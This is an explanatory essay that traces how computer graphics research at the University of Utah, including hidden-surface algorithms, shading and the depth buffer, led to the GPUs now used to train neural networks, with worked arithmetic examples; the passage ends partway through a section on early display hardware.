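# From computer graphics at the University of Utah to the GPUs that train neural networks

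## Why drawing pictures and training neural networks need similar machines

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that draws images by doing many small calculations at once. Engineers designed the first ones for video games. They now use the same kind of chip to train most large AI systems, which means adjusting, step by step, the billions of numbers that determine how a neural network responds to its input. Some of the ideas in the GPU go back to the University of Utah, where the US Defense Department's research agency, then called ARPA, began funding a computer graphics programme in the 1960s. Flight simulators and engineering workstations used these ideas before home computers did.

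For most of the history of graphics hardware, nobody was designing it with neural networks in mind. It suits them partly by coincidence, but also because drawing pictures and training neural networks both consist mostly of a huge number of multiplications and additions, and most of the steps don't have to wait for one another. The easiest way to see how far the similarity goes is to follow one triangle to the screen and then one batch of examples through a network.

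### One triangle on its way to the screen

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each a dot of a single colour. The computer stores the grid in a frame buffer, an area of memory that holds one colour value for each pixel, and the display reads that memory over and over.

A three-dimensional scene starts as a list of surfaces. Graphics programs approximate curved surfaces with polygons, which are flat shapes with straight edges. They nearly always use triangles, because any three points lie in one plane. Each corner of a polygon is called a vertex and has three coordinates, x, y and z. Rendering turns the list of vertices into the grid of colours that makes up the image, and a game does this about 60 times a second.

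The steps come in a fixed order, which engineers call the graphics pipeline. Suppose the triangle is part of the wing of a model aeroplane:

1. **Transform.** The designer drew the wing in coordinates of its own, with the origin somewhere in the fuselage. The machine recalculates each vertex so that the viewer sits at the origin and looks along the z axis.
2. **Clip.** It throws away whatever falls outside the field of view. If the edge of the picture cuts through the triangle, it trims the triangle.
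3. **Convert to pixels.** It works out where the three corners land on the screen and which pixels lie between them. (The usual word is rasterization.)
4. **Decide what is visible.** Another triangle, nearer the viewer, may already occupy some of those pixels. Modern GPUs settle this with a depth buffer, a memory that holds the distance of the nearest surface found so far at each pixel.
5. **Colour.** It computes each pixel's colour from the lights, the material and perhaps an image draped over the surface, and writes the result to the frame buffer. Real machines often mix steps 4 and 5.

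The transform is the step with the matrix in it. Take a vertex at (3, 2, 1), and suppose the aeroplane has to make a quarter turn about the z axis and then move 5 units along x, 1 along y and 9 along z. Graphics programmers first add a fourth coordinate, w, and set it to 1. That looks like pointless baggage, but it lets a single 4×4 table of numbers, a matrix, do the turning and the moving together. The rows of the matrix here are (0, −1, 0, 5), (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 9) and (0, 0, 0, 1). To get each new coordinate, the machine multiplies one row by the vertex, entry by entry, and adds up:

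```
x' = 0·3 + (−1)·2 + 0·1 + 5·1 =  3
y' = 1·3 +   0·2  + 0·1 + 1·1 =  4
z' = 0·3 +   0·2  + 1·1 + 9·1 = 10
w' = 0·3 +   0·2  + 0·1 + 1·1 =  1
```

Each row takes four multiplications and three additions, so the vertex takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions. Movements can also be chained: the propeller turns on the wing, the wing tilts with the aeroplane, and the aeroplane flies past the camera. The chain takes no more arithmetic per vertex than a single movement, because the program can multiply the matrices together beforehand and apply only the product.

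The fourth coordinate also handles perspective. Distant things look smaller, so x and y have to be divided by distance. A projection matrix puts the distance into w, which here changes from 1 to 10. Dividing by w then gives x = 0.3 and y = 0.4. On a screen of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels that spans −1 to 1 in both directions, the vertex lands 650 pixels from the left and 700 from the bottom. Division is slow compared with multiplication, but *High performance graphics with the IMS T800*, a guide to programming a British parallel processor of the 1980s, points out that the machine can put off the division until after clipping, when there may be far fewer points left.

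Those four lines of arithmetic don't depend on any other vertex, so a machine with a thousand multipliers could work on many vertices at once, in any order, and get the same picture. Pixels are nearly as independent, except where several triangles cover the same pixel. Drawing pictures also takes a lot of arithmetic. The University of Illinois Chicago lecture notes *Evolution of Graphics Pipelines* show graphics hardware going from 100,000 vertices a second to 10 million by the late 1990s, and from 50 million pixels a second to a billion. Ten million vertices a second means 160 million multiplications a second for the transform alone.

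### A layer of a neural network

A neural network is a chain of layers, and the simplest kind of layer also multiplies its input by a matrix. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each output is a weighted sum, found by multiplying every input by its own weight and adding the products. The weights form a matrix with one row per output. The layer then applies a simple function to each output separately, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a function like this between them, two layers in a row could be combined into one, just as the aeroplane's movements were.

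The vertex transform above uses the same arithmetic as the weighted-sum part of a layer with four inputs, four outputs and 16 weights that a programmer chose. Layers in large networks are much bigger. One with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights.

During training, a network usually processes a batch of examples at once, say 512 photographs. The 512 input lists, placed side by side as columns, form a second matrix, so the layer multiplies one matrix by another. In Nvidia's *Linear/Fully-Connected Layers User's Guide*, the weight matrix has one row per output and one column per input, and the result has one column per example. Each entry in the result is a sum of products that doesn't depend on any other entry. Other kinds of layer reduce to the same operation with some rearranging, including the convolutional layers common in image recognition, which slide a small set of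 weights across a picture.

The network starts with more or less random weights. In each training step, the program runs a batch through all the layers (the forward pass) and measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. In the backward pass, it works back from the last layer and computes how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. This takes two more matrix products per layer, one to find the effect of the layer's own weights and one to pass the error back to the previous layer. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats the process with the next batch, thousands or millions of times.

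The amount of arithmetic needed to train a language model is easy to estimate. In *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (2025), Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind count six operations per weight for each word or word fragment: two in the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and four in the backward pass. This leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text. By this rule, a model with 16 billion weights that trains on a trillion words or word fragments needs about 10²³ operations. One H100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022, would take about three years to do them at its theoretical top speed, which it never quite reaches.

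### Calculations per number moved

A neural network's weights and inputs are stored in memory chips next to the processor. The processor has to fetch these numbers before it can multiply them, and fetching a number takes far longer than multiplying it. So the speed of a computation depends heavily on its arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations it does for each number moved to or from memory.

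Matrix multiplication does very well by this measure. Multiplying two n×n matrices produces n² entries, each the sum of n products, so it takes n³ multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition, counted as a pair). But the machine only has to read two matrices and write one, which is 3n² numbers. The intensity is n³ divided by 3n², or n/3, and it grows as the matrices grow. For n = 1,000 that is a billion multiply-adds on three million numbers, or 333 for each number moved. (This assumes the chip reuses every number fully once it has it, which programs approach by cutting the matrices into tiles.)

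| Operation | Multiply-adds | Numbers moved | Multiply-adds per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vertex through a 4×4 matrix already on the chip | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| One example through a 1,000×1,000 layer | 1,000,000 | 1,002,000 | about 1 |
| 1,000 examples through the same layer | 1,000,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 333 |

The last two rows show why batches matter so much. The chip fetches the same million weights whether it processes one example or a thousand, but with a thousand it uses each weight a thousand times instead of once.

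Whether 333 multiply-adds per number is enough to keep a chip busy depends on the chip. In *All About Rooflines*, another chapter of the same textbook, Austin and colleagues divide a chip's peak calculating speed by the speed of its memory. For the H100, with 16-bit numbers, the result is about 300 multiply-adds per number. Below that, part of the chip sits idle until data arrives. So a product of two 1,000×1,000 matrices only just keeps an H100 busy, and a smaller one doesn't. Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives figures for the V100, an older chip with a threshold of about 139. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs reaches 315 with a batch of 512, but only 1 with a batch of one.

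Austin and colleagues argue that this property explains "in large part" why researchers favour networks made mostly of matrix products, because such networks still use the hardware well when they get bigger. That seems right, and it means the chips, which already suited neural networks, also influenced which ones researchers chose.

Neural networks also do work other than matrix products. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) measured one layer of BERT, a language model from Google, during training. Matrix products and closely related operations accounted for 99.8 per cent of the arithmetic but only 61 per cent of the running time. The other 39 per cent went on steps like replacing negative numbers with zero, in which the chip fetches each number from memory, does very little arithmetic on it and writes it back. Speeding up these steps takes faster memory rather than faster multipliers.

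### Finishing one task soon, or many per second

A computer's central processing unit (CPU) can do all of this arithmetic too, but it is designed to finish each sequence of instructions as soon as possible, because most programs are long sequences in which each step needs the result of the one before. CPU designers use much of the chip for caches, which are small, fast memories that keep recent data close by, and for circuitry that controls the flow of instructions. GPU designers use more of the chip for arithmetic units. According to Nvidia's current programming guide, a CPU runs a few tens of threads (sequences of instructions) at once, while a GPU runs thousands, each more slowly.

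A GPU can take longer than a CPU to process one vertex but finish a large batch sooner. Suppose one CPU core transforms a vertex in 10 nanoseconds, while a GPU takes 500 nanoseconds but works on 5,000 vertices at once. The CPU core would transform a single vertex fifty times faster, but it would need 10 milliseconds for a million vertices, while the GPU would need 0.1 milliseconds.

This trade works for graphics because viewers can't tell when any particular pixel was finished, as long as the whole picture is ready within a sixtieth of a second. It works for training because nobody needs the result for one photograph before the rest of the batch is done. The slack also helps with slow memory. When one thread has to wait for data, the GPU switches to another that already has its data, so it needs many more threads than it has arithmetic units. A GPU performs poorly without enough separate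 work. Nvidia's performance guide gives the example of a single thread that fetches 16 bytes and does 16,000 operations on them, which is a very high arithmetic intensity but leaves nearly the whole chip idle.

### Where the likeness stops

Graphics and neural networks both need a large amount of independent arithmetic and fast memory to feed it. Both also use matrix maths, which people often cite to explain the GPU's success in AI, but that explains little. As the table above shows, a 4×4 transform does two multiply-adds per number moved, while a large layer does hundreds. The matrices in graphics stay tiny however detailed the scene becomes, because more detail means more vertices, not larger matrices.

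Early graphics hardware was also fixed-function, meaning that its operations were wired into the circuits and could not be reprogrammed. It could not have trained a neural network, however fast it was. In principle, one could split a 1,000×1,000 weight matrix into 62,500 blocks of 4×4 and send each block through a vertex transformer. But each group of four outputs is the sum of 250 partial results, and the pipeline had no way to add them up because it sent each transformed vertex straight to the clipping stage.

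A graphics pipeline turns vertices into pixels using a matrix that stays as the programmer set it. Training has to change the matrix, so the machine must also keep the results of every layer, work backwards through them and update the weights. Training also needs more precision than the traditional pipeline provided. That pipeline stored each colour component as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is precise enough for the eye. If weights were stored this way on a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest possible step would be about 0.004, and a change of 0.001 would be rounded to zero.

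Graphics hardware wired for drawing pictures did eventually become programmable. Nvidia's programming guide dates the first fully programmable pipeline stages to 2003 at the latest, and CUDA, its system for running any kind of program on its GPUs, to 2006. In between, according to Nvidia's own history, *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*, scientists ran calculations on early programmable GPUs by writing the calculations as shaders, the small programs that normally position vertices and colour pixels. It remains to explain how the hardware became programmable enough for other work when nearly everyone who paid for it wanted pictures.

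## Utah's graphics programme and its rendering algorithms, 1965–1978

The US Defense Department, through its research agency ARPA, was the first large funder of computer graphics at Utah. In 1965 David Evans left a professorship at Berkeley and went home to Utah to start a computer science programme at the state university. The following year Robert Taylor, who directed ARPA's computing office, gave him a grant for a project called "Graphical Man-Machine Communication". The historian Jeffrey Yost, in *From a Teapot to Toy Story, and Beyond*, puts the grant at $5 million from 1966 to 1972.

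This was a great deal of money for a new programme, but ARPA gave MIT far more. Since 1963 the same office had been funding MIT's Project MAC, which worked on artificial intelligence and time-sharing (letting many people use one computer at once). Project MAC also had six years of funding, totalling at least $12 million. It received $2 million a year at first and later more than $3 million, while Utah averaged about $830,000. MIT had also been building computers with military money since the early 1950s.

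ARPA wanted a centre of excellence in computer graphics and, judging from the project's title, wanted graphics as a way for people to work with computers. Evans shared this interest. According to the Utah Computer History Project's *High Performance Analysis*, he thought that small, interactive computers could help people in creative work. He told a conference in 1967 that he had seen computers become more than a million times better at repetitive tasks, but that until very recently there had been little progress in using them to help people create things. The J. Willard Marriott Library's *Computer Graphics at the University of Utah* notes that the grant was for graphics alone. The department reported on its graphics research to ARPA until 1973.

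Ivan Sutherland joined Evans in 1968. He was already famous in the field for Sketchpad, a program for drawing on a computer screen that he wrote for his 1963 dissertation at MIT. In 1964, at 26, he became director of the ARPA office that Taylor later ran. He was teaching at Harvard when he and Evans decided to start a company, and one of them had to move. Sutherland later said that he moved because he had only two children and Evans had seven.

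The two men recruited widely. Henri Gouraud and Bui Tuong Phong came from France, and Evans deliberately admitted students he considered "odd ducks". Yost thinks this culture mattered more than the money. He formed that impression partly at a reunion, though, and concedes that the speakers there had successful careers.

The equipment used to make pictures in 1968 was clumsy. A Univac mainframe did the calculations and sent the result to a smaller computer, a PDP-8, which steered an oscilloscope's beam while a camera recorded the trace. The finished picture existed only on film, and a colour picture took several exposures through different filters.

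### Deciding which surface is in front

When a line drawing of a cube shows all twelve edges, a viewer can't tell which face is nearer. To make the cube look solid, a program has to leave out whatever the nearer faces hide. This is the hidden-surface problem, and several of Utah's early graphics dissertations are about it.

Lawrence Roberts found the first known solution to the hidden-line problem at MIT in 1963. His program tested each edge against each object and calculated exactly which parts of the edge the object hid, so the picture stayed correct at any enlargement. But Sutherland, Sproull and Schumacker point out in *A Characterization of Ten Hidden-Surface Algorithms* (1974) that the work grows roughly as the square of the number of objects, so ten times as many objects take about a hundred times as long.

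Evans proposed giving up exactness. A display with 512 rows of 512 dots can't show anything finer than a dot, so the program only has to find the nearest surface at each dot. The number of dots therefore limits how many places the program has to check, however complicated the scene is. In *A Real Time Visible Surface Algorithm*, Watkins (1970) credits Evans with this principle, which appeared in a 1967 paper by Evans and three Utah colleagues, Chris Wylie, Gordon Romney and Alan Erdahl.

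A program that checks each of 2,500 polygons at each of 250,000 pixels makes 625 million checks for one picture. Nearly all of them are unnecessary, because neighbouring pixels usually show the same surface. Sutherland and colleagues call this kind of regularity coherence, and they found that all ten methods they compared depended on some form of it. The methods differ mainly in what they sort first and which form of coherence they use to reduce the sorting.

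The 1967 program worked through the picture one horizontal line at a time. It sorted the triangles by their highest corner so that it could ignore those that didn't reach the current line. Along each line, it compared depths only where a triangle's edge crossed the line, because the nearest triangle can't change between crossings unless one triangle passes through another.

### Warnock's squares

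John Warnock, who later co-founded Adobe, took a different route in his dissertation. Warnock (1969), in *A Hidden Surface Algorithm for Computer Generated Halftone Pictures*, describes looking at a table with pencils on it. The eye passes quickly over the bare wood and dwells on the pencils. His program distributes its effort in a similar way:

1. Start with the whole picture as one square. Divide the polygons into those that surround the square, those that partly overlap it or lie inside it, and those that miss it.
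2. If every polygon misses the square, it is background. If one of the surrounding polygons is nearer than all the others at all four corners, that polygon fills the square.
3. If neither is true, cut the square into four and repeat the process for each quarter.
4. Stop at the size of a pixel and take the nearest surface there.

A picture 512 pixels wide takes at most nine rounds of cutting to reach single pixels. The program finishes with large empty areas after one or two rounds, and the small squares cluster along the visible edges. It also has fewer polygons to check as the squares shrink. A polygon that misses or surrounds a square also misses or surrounds all its quarters, so the program doesn't need to test it again inside that square.

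This method produced results in the wrong order for a television, which draws pixels from left to right and top to bottom. It finished one corner of the picture, then a patch somewhere else, so the system had to store and sort the results before displaying them.

### Watkins's lines

Gary Watkins designed his method for a machine that would produce 30 pictures a second, so he went back to working line by line. ARPA paid for his work and Warnock's under the same contract.

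A polygon covers a segment of each screen line it crosses, and the ends of the segment lie on the polygon's edges. Along an edge, the horizontal position x and the depth each change by a fixed amount from one line to the next. If an edge is at x = 100 on one line and moves 0.4 to the right per line, it is at 100.4 on the next. The machine can therefore follow an edge down the screen with two additions per line, one for x and one for depth.

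The machine keeps the segments in a list, sorted from left to right. On the next line the list is almost always still in order. In Watkins's ten test scenes, at most 4 per cent of segments had to move. He also reused the visible edges of the previous line to divide the new line into spans. In each span, the machine searches for a single segment that is nearest all the way across. If it finds one, it outputs that segment. Otherwise, it shortens the span and tries again.

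Even the depth comparison avoids multiplication. The machine repeatedly cuts a segment at its midpoint until one segment is clearly in front. Finding each midpoint takes one addition and a division by two, which in binary only shifts the digits one place. A comparison took between two and three rounds of addition on average.

When Watkins simulated his design in 1970, he found that the bottleneck was memory, although he had expected it to be arithmetic. Fetching and storing segments took up the machine's time, even with only a few dozen of them. He proposed a special memory that would deliver 300 bits at a time with a cycle of 200 nanoseconds. Memory can also limit the speed of modern GPUs, a problem now measured by arithmetic intensity.

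Watkins's comparison with Warnock's method also concerns memory. For one test scene with many visible edges, a version of Warnock's program made 1,005,826 accesses to stored data, against 47,030 for Watkins's. The two programs organised their data differently, so the counts aren't perfectly comparable, but the 21-fold difference is large enough to allow for that. Warnock's method also needed the whole scene in fast memory, while Watkins's needed only the polygons on the current line.

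The simulation ran in Fortran on a PDP-10 and was far from real time, taking two and a half minutes to render a church made of 345 blocks. Watkins's hardware followed soon after. In 1972 Sutherland's students painted points and lines on his wife's Volkswagen, measured it, and used the hardware to put shaded pictures of the car on film.

### The same problem elsewhere

Only three of the ten hidden-surface methods in the 1974 survey came from Utah. General Electric solved the problem in real time before Utah did. It began work in 1965, and its system for NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center was running by 1968.

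In a simulator the scenery mostly stays put while the viewer moves, so General Electric's engineers, among them Robert Schumacker, worked out much of the front-to-back order in advance. The faces of a simple object can often have a fixed order that is right from every viewpoint, once the machine drops the faces that point away from the viewer. To order the objects themselves, the engineers placed imaginary planes between them. If the viewer is on the left of a plane, anything on the left comes before anything on the right. So for each picture the machine only had to find out which side of each plane the viewer was on. The method worked only for a restricted kind of scene, and people sometimes had to split objects by hand to make the ordering work.

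Jack Bouknight at the University of Illinois extended the line-by-line method in 1969 to polygons that pass through one another, a year before Watkins finished. Martin Newell, Richard Newell and Tom Sancha at the Computer-Aided Design Centre in Cambridge, England, published a different method in 1972. Their program paints the polygons in order from farthest to nearest, so that nearer ones cover those behind, as in an oil painting. Where two polygons overlap in depth, it runs a series of tests, and if each hides part of the other, it cuts one in two. They also produced transparency by letting a polygon only partly cover what was already painted.

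The Cambridge group didn't have the frame buffer needed to paint over earlier results, so their program kept lists of the visible pieces of each line. Sutherland and colleagues think the Cambridge group worked without knowing the details of the General Electric system, although the two methods are closely related. Martin Newell then went to Utah for his doctorate. His digital model of a teapot from a Salt Lake City department store became the standard test object of computer graphics.

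### Gouraud and Phong shading

After the program has found which surface a pixel shows, it must compute a colour. Warnock made brightness proportional to the cosine of the angle between the direction of the light and the surface normal, a line at right angles to the surface. The cosine is 1 when the surface faces the light and 0.5 at 60 degrees. With this rule alone, two parallel surfaces, one behind the other, get the same shade and the edge between them disappears, so he also made brightness fall with distance. The physical law uses the square of the distance, but that looked unnatural, so he used the distance itself.

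Warnock's colour pictures still looked like tinted black-and-white ones. They lacked the white light that bounces off a surface without taking on its colour, so he added a second term for it, the same cosine raised to a power. With a power of 10, the term falls from 1 to 0.24 when the surface turns 30 degrees away from the light, which produces a small, sharp highlight and makes the object look shiny. He admitted that the formulas were not physically sound but kept them because they worked.

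None of this helped with curved surfaces. A sphere made of polygons looked like a cut gem because the surface normal, and therefore the brightness, changed abruptly from one polygon to the next. The method in Gouraud's 1971 dissertation removed these jumps in brightness. It computes the brightness only at each polygon's corners, using normals chosen to match the curved surface that the polygons approximate, and interpolates across the rest of the polygon.

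Take a triangle with brightness 0.9 at the top corner, 0.3 at the bottom left and 0.5 at the bottom right. On the line halfway down, the left and right edges are each halfway between two corners. Suppose the right edge is ten pixels from the left:

```
left edge:   (0.9 + 0.3) / 2      = 0.60
right edge:  (0.9 + 0.5) / 2      = 0.70
step:        (0.70 − 0.60) / 10   = 0.01
pixels:      0.60, 0.61, 0.62, 0.63 ... 0.70
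```

After the set-up, computing each pixel's brightness takes one addition. Neighbouring triangles use the same two corners along their shared edge, so the brightness matches there and the edge becomes hard to see. The outline of the sphere still has corners, since the method changes only the shading. Gouraud tried it on a model of his wife Sylvie's face.

Interpolation can't produce anything brighter than the brightest corner, and so it loses highlights that fall in the middle of a polygon. Phong's method, which he published in 1975, interpolates the normals and computes the light afresh at every pixel. Suppose that the light comes from straight above, and that the normal leans 30 degrees to the left at one end of a line and 30 degrees to the right at the other. In coordinates, the two normals are (−0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, 0.87). Halfway along, their average is (0, 0.87). The program stretches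 that back to length 1 and gets (0, 1), which points straight at the light. With Warnock's highlight term and a power of 10, the two methods give:

| Position along the line | Left end | One quarter | Middle | Three quarters | Right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gouraud: interpolate brightness | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Phong: interpolate normals | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

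Gouraud shading misses the highlight completely. Phong's own highlight formula also depends on the viewer's position, which matters for a real picture but not for this comparison. Phong shading requires much more computation. For each pixel, it interpolates the three coordinates of the normal, takes a square root to restore the normal's length, and evaluates the whole lighting formula, while Gouraud shading needs only an addition.

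### Catmull's patches, textures and depth buffer

Edwin Catmull, who later co-founded Pixar, had used both Watkins's hardware and Gouraud's shading to make films. In an early paper, *A System for Computer Generated Movies*, he called the restriction to polygons severe for shapes such as spheres and skin. His dissertation, *A subdivision algorithm for computer display of curved surfaces* (Catmull, 1974), removed that restriction by building objects from curved patches and cutting each patch into smaller pieces until a piece is the size of a pixel. Warnock's earlier algorithm had divided the picture rather than the object. Catmull's method is very slow in general, but he found a fast version for bicubic patches, one useful family of curved patches.

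The patches also gave him a way to put photographs on surfaces, which is now called texture mapping. Every point on a patch has two coordinates, u and v, which run from 0 to 1 across the patch in two directions. A program can use them to look up a colour in the photograph. For the point at u = 0.25 and v = 0.5, it takes the colour a quarter of the way across and halfway up. The photograph then bends with the surface, and nobody has to model each brick in a wall or hair in a carpet as a separate shape.

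James Blinn and Martin Newell, also students at Utah, refined Catmull's method in 1976 and added simulated reflections. Their paper, *Texture and Reflection in Computer Generated Images*, reports that a 512 by 512 pixel picture took about 25 minutes to render without texture, and that texture or reflection added only about 10 per cent to that time. In his 1978 dissertation, Blinn used a pattern to tilt the surface normals, which made a smooth surface look bumpy. Frank Crow, another Utah student, had worked out in 1976 how to smooth the jagged edges that come from sampling a picture only at separate points.

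Cutting patches into pixel-sized pieces creates a difficulty for all the methods described so far, because they depend on sorting, and there are now hundreds of thousands of pieces. The depth buffer, with its stored distance for every pixel, gets rid of the sorting. At the start, the machine sets every distance as far away as possible. Suppose that three surfaces cover the same pixel and arrive in an arbitrary order:

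1. A red surface at distance 8 arrives. It is nearer than the starting value, so the machine stores red and 8.
2. A green surface at distance 12 arrives. 12 is more than 8, so the machine ignores it.
3. A blue surface at distance 5 arrives. The machine replaces red and 8 with blue and 5.

The result is blue whatever order the surfaces are drawn in. The machine can draw each surface and then discard it, without storing a list of the whole scene. It also draws intersecting surfaces correctly with no extra work. Transparency is harder, because the buffer stores only one surface per pixel and a transparent surface has to be combined with the one behind it.

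Three works from 1974 describe the depth buffer, though histories of graphics usually credit it to Catmull's dissertation. Sutherland and colleagues described the method in March, in one paragraph of an appendix, without naming it or crediting an inventor, but they did thank Catmull for many discussions. The report version of Catmull's dissertation dates from December. Wolfgang Straßer described the same idea that year in his own dissertation at the Technical University of Berlin. The idea is simple, and probably several people had it as soon as they could imagine having enough memory for it.

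### What the methods cost in 1974

In the appendix where the depth buffer appears, Sutherland and colleagues also estimated how much work each method would need to draw three invented scenes at 500 by 500 pixels. The simplest was a house with 100 faces turned towards the viewer. The second had 2,500 such faces, about what a ship simulator might need for a recognisable New York harbour. The third was the same harbour with 60,000, meant to anticipate needs a few years ahead. They assumed that an average of three of these faces overlapped at each pixel in every scene.

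They counted a simple step, such as comparing two numbers, as one operation, and gave harder steps a weight of 10, 20, 30 or 100. These are the totals for most of the methods:

| Method | 100 faces | 2,500 faces | 60,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts (MIT) | 2.4 million | 510 million | 31 billion |
| Schumacker and colleagues (General Electric) | 4.2 million | 25 million | 170 million |
| Newell, Newell and Sancha (Cambridge) | 140,000 | 1.4 million | 71 million |
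| Warnock (Utah) | 1.5 million | 9 million | 43 million |
| Romney and colleagues (Utah) | 770,000 | 2.9 million | 14 million |
| Watkins (Utah) and Bouknight (Illinois) | 470,000 | 3 million | 64 million |
| Checking every face at every pixel | 2.5 billion | 62 billion | 1,500 billion |
| Depth buffer | 7.5 million | 7.5 million | 7.5 million |

Roberts's exact method becomes impractical for large scenes because its computation grows with the square of the scene's size. Without a depth memory, checking every face at every pixel is impractical for scenes of any size, and the survey calls it "ridiculously expensive" even for the house. With a depth memory, the house and the other two scenes each take 7.5 million operations.

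The constant figure looks like a misprint, but it follows from the assumptions. The depth buffer does its work once for each pixel of each face. The survey gives that work a weight of 10. With three layers of faces over 250,000 pixels, there are 750,000 face pixels to process, however many faces they belong to:

```
100 faces     × 7,500 pixels each = 750,000
2,500 faces   ×   300 pixels each = 750,000
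60,000 faces  ×  12.5 pixels each = 750,000

10 × 500 × 500 × 3 = 7,500,000 operations
```

Adding detail makes the faces smaller but leaves their total area the same. If the scene had six layers instead of three, the computation would double. The estimate leaves out the work of preparing each face, which hardly matters for a face of 7,500 pixels but must matter for one of 12.5, so the actual computation would rise somewhat towards the right of the table.

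Watkins's method behaves differently. For the house, comparing depths takes 450,000 of its 470,000 operations. For the large harbour, keeping the list of segments in order takes about 50 million of 64 million operations. The program inserts 240,000 edges, each into a list of about 420 segments, and searches half the list on average each time. The number of edges and the length of the list both grow with the scene, so the number of operations, which depends on their product, grows faster than either.

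The depth buffer needs 16 times as much computation as Watkins's method for the house, two and a half times as much for the first harbour, and about an eighth as much for the large harbour. The survey calls its estimates "helpful, not authoritative", and cautions that only differences of a hundredfold or more are hard to attribute to errors in them. By that standard, the depth buffer is clearly faster than Roberts's exact method for the large harbour, but not clearly faster than the methods from General Electric, Cambridge, Utah and Illinois. Romney's method stays within a factor of two of the depth buffer even there, although it accepts only triangles that don't pass through one another. The trend across scenes is more convincing than any single number, with the sorting methods slowing down as scenes get richer while the depth buffer barely does.

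### The price of a distance for every pixel

The drawback was the amount of memory required. According to the survey, programs of the time typically stored depth in 18 or 20 bits per pixel. At 20 bits, an image of 250,000 pixels needs 5 million bits for depth. Colour, at 8 bits per pixel, adds 2 million, for a total of 7 million bits, or 875 kilobytes.

Semiconductor memory cost very roughly a cent a bit in the early 1970s, so the memory for one screen would have cost about $70,000, or about a month of Utah's ARPA grant. A well-funded laboratory could have bought it, but it would have been hard to put into a product. The Utah researchers were also short of memory for programs and data. In a June 1972 report quoted by the J. Willard Marriott Library, they complained that the memory available to one user couldn't hold what they needed to produce a picture of some sailboats.

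Watkins's machine needed far less memory than the depth buffer. Its test scenes never had more than 50 segments in use at once. If each took 300 bits, the width of the memory he proposed, they would need 15,000 bits in total, less than a four-hundredth of what the depth buffer needs. The machine didn't need a frame buffer either. It produced results in the order the display drew them, so it could send them almost straight to the screen, with only a small store in between to even out the flow.

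Speed was a second obstacle. To draw 30 pictures a second, at 750,000 face pixels per picture, a depth buffer has to process 22.5 million face pixels a second. That leaves 44 nanoseconds for each one to fetch a stored distance, compare it and perhaps write a new one. The memory Watkins had in mind took 200 nanoseconds for a single access, so a real-time depth buffer would have needed at least five such memories working in parallel, and more to allow for the writing. Because the method replaces sorting with a huge number of memory accesses and only a trivial comparison for each pixel, it has a very low arithmetic intensity, as described in the previous section.

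Memory soon became cheaper, and frame buffers became more common as a result. Ronald Baecker (1979), in *Digital Video Display Systems and Dynamic Graphics*, dates digital video displays to the late 1960s but says they became a viable alternative to line-drawing displays only in the mid-1970s. Two Utah graduates of that period, James Clark and Henry Fuchs, later helped move graphics onto chips. In 1974, however, producing solid-looking pictures in real time still required a sorting algorithm, and Evans and Sutherland's company was already selling hardware that implemented Watkins's method.

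## The first graphics machines: Evans &amp; Sutherland and the flight simulators, 1968–1980

An early computer display drew a picture as separate dots. The program gave it an x and a y value, and it flashed a dot at that position. Each dot faded almost at once, so the computer had to plot every dot again many times a second to keep the picture on the screen. The IBM 704, a large machine of the 1950s, took 140 microseconds to plot each dot. At 30 repetitions a second, it could sustain about 240 dots if it did nothing else, and the screen went black whenever the program did other work.

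So engineers began to move drawing off the main computer. *Graphic 2 Overview* describes one arrangement in which a controller kept finished pictures on a magnetic drum and redrew them without the main computer's help. But the computer still had to react to everything the users did. Three consoles took up all its time, and activity at one slowed the response at the others. Another approach was to put a small general-purpose computer next to the display.

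### The wheel of reincarnation

T. H. Myer and Ivan Sutherland described where this can lead in a 1968 paper, *On the Design of Display Processors*. A display processor is the circuitry that fetches a picture from memory and drives the screen. It starts out simple and grows:

1. The main computer plots every dot itself.
2. The designers add a channel that reads a list of coordinates from memory and plots them one after another. The computer is now free for other work.
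3. They add a jump command, which sends the channel to another part of memory. A picture can now consist of several lists that the channel runs through in a loop, and the program can change one list without copying the rest.
4. They add subroutines. If the letter A appears twenty times, the channel draws the same stored A at twenty positions and returns each time to where it left off.
5. They add arithmetic and conditional commands, so that the display processor can work out the points of a straight line from its two ends.
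6. The display processor is now a computer, and it is so busy calculating that it struggles to keep the picture on the screen. Somebody suggests giving it a simple channel that reads a list of coordinates from memory, which is step 2 again.

A designer who makes the full cycle of changes, each of which looks like an improvement, ends up with the original design plus one more computer to pay for, and can then start again. Myer and Sutherland called this the wheel of reincarnation and wrote that they had spent "a long time trapped on that wheel".

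They got off it by deciding that general computing power belonged in the central system, where every program could use it. If the display needed more power than the system had, they would enlarge the system and keep the display processor simple. They also thought the right design depended on how far the display was from the main computer, since a distant display can't rely on that computer as easily.

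Their rule applied to general-purpose computing, not to arithmetic that no general-purpose computer could do in time. Sutherland was building hardware for that kind of arithmetic at Harvard.

### One line through the Harvard hardware

The project was a head-mounted display. The wearer looked through half-silvered mirrors at two tiny cathode ray tubes and saw the computer's drawing overlaid on the room. A mechanical arm from the ceiling measured the head's position, and the drawing had to change whenever the head moved. In *Hardware for a Three-Dimensional Display*, Sutherland (1968) set a target of 3,000 lines redrawn 30 times a second, which allows about 11 microseconds per line. Programs of the time took 1 to 10 milliseconds just to clip a line, so clipping one such picture would have taken 3 to 30 seconds.

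Part of the money came from the CIA. In an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2023), Sutherland remembers an unclassified contract worth about $80,000, which led to a public row at Harvard. ARPA and the Office of Naval Research also contributed.

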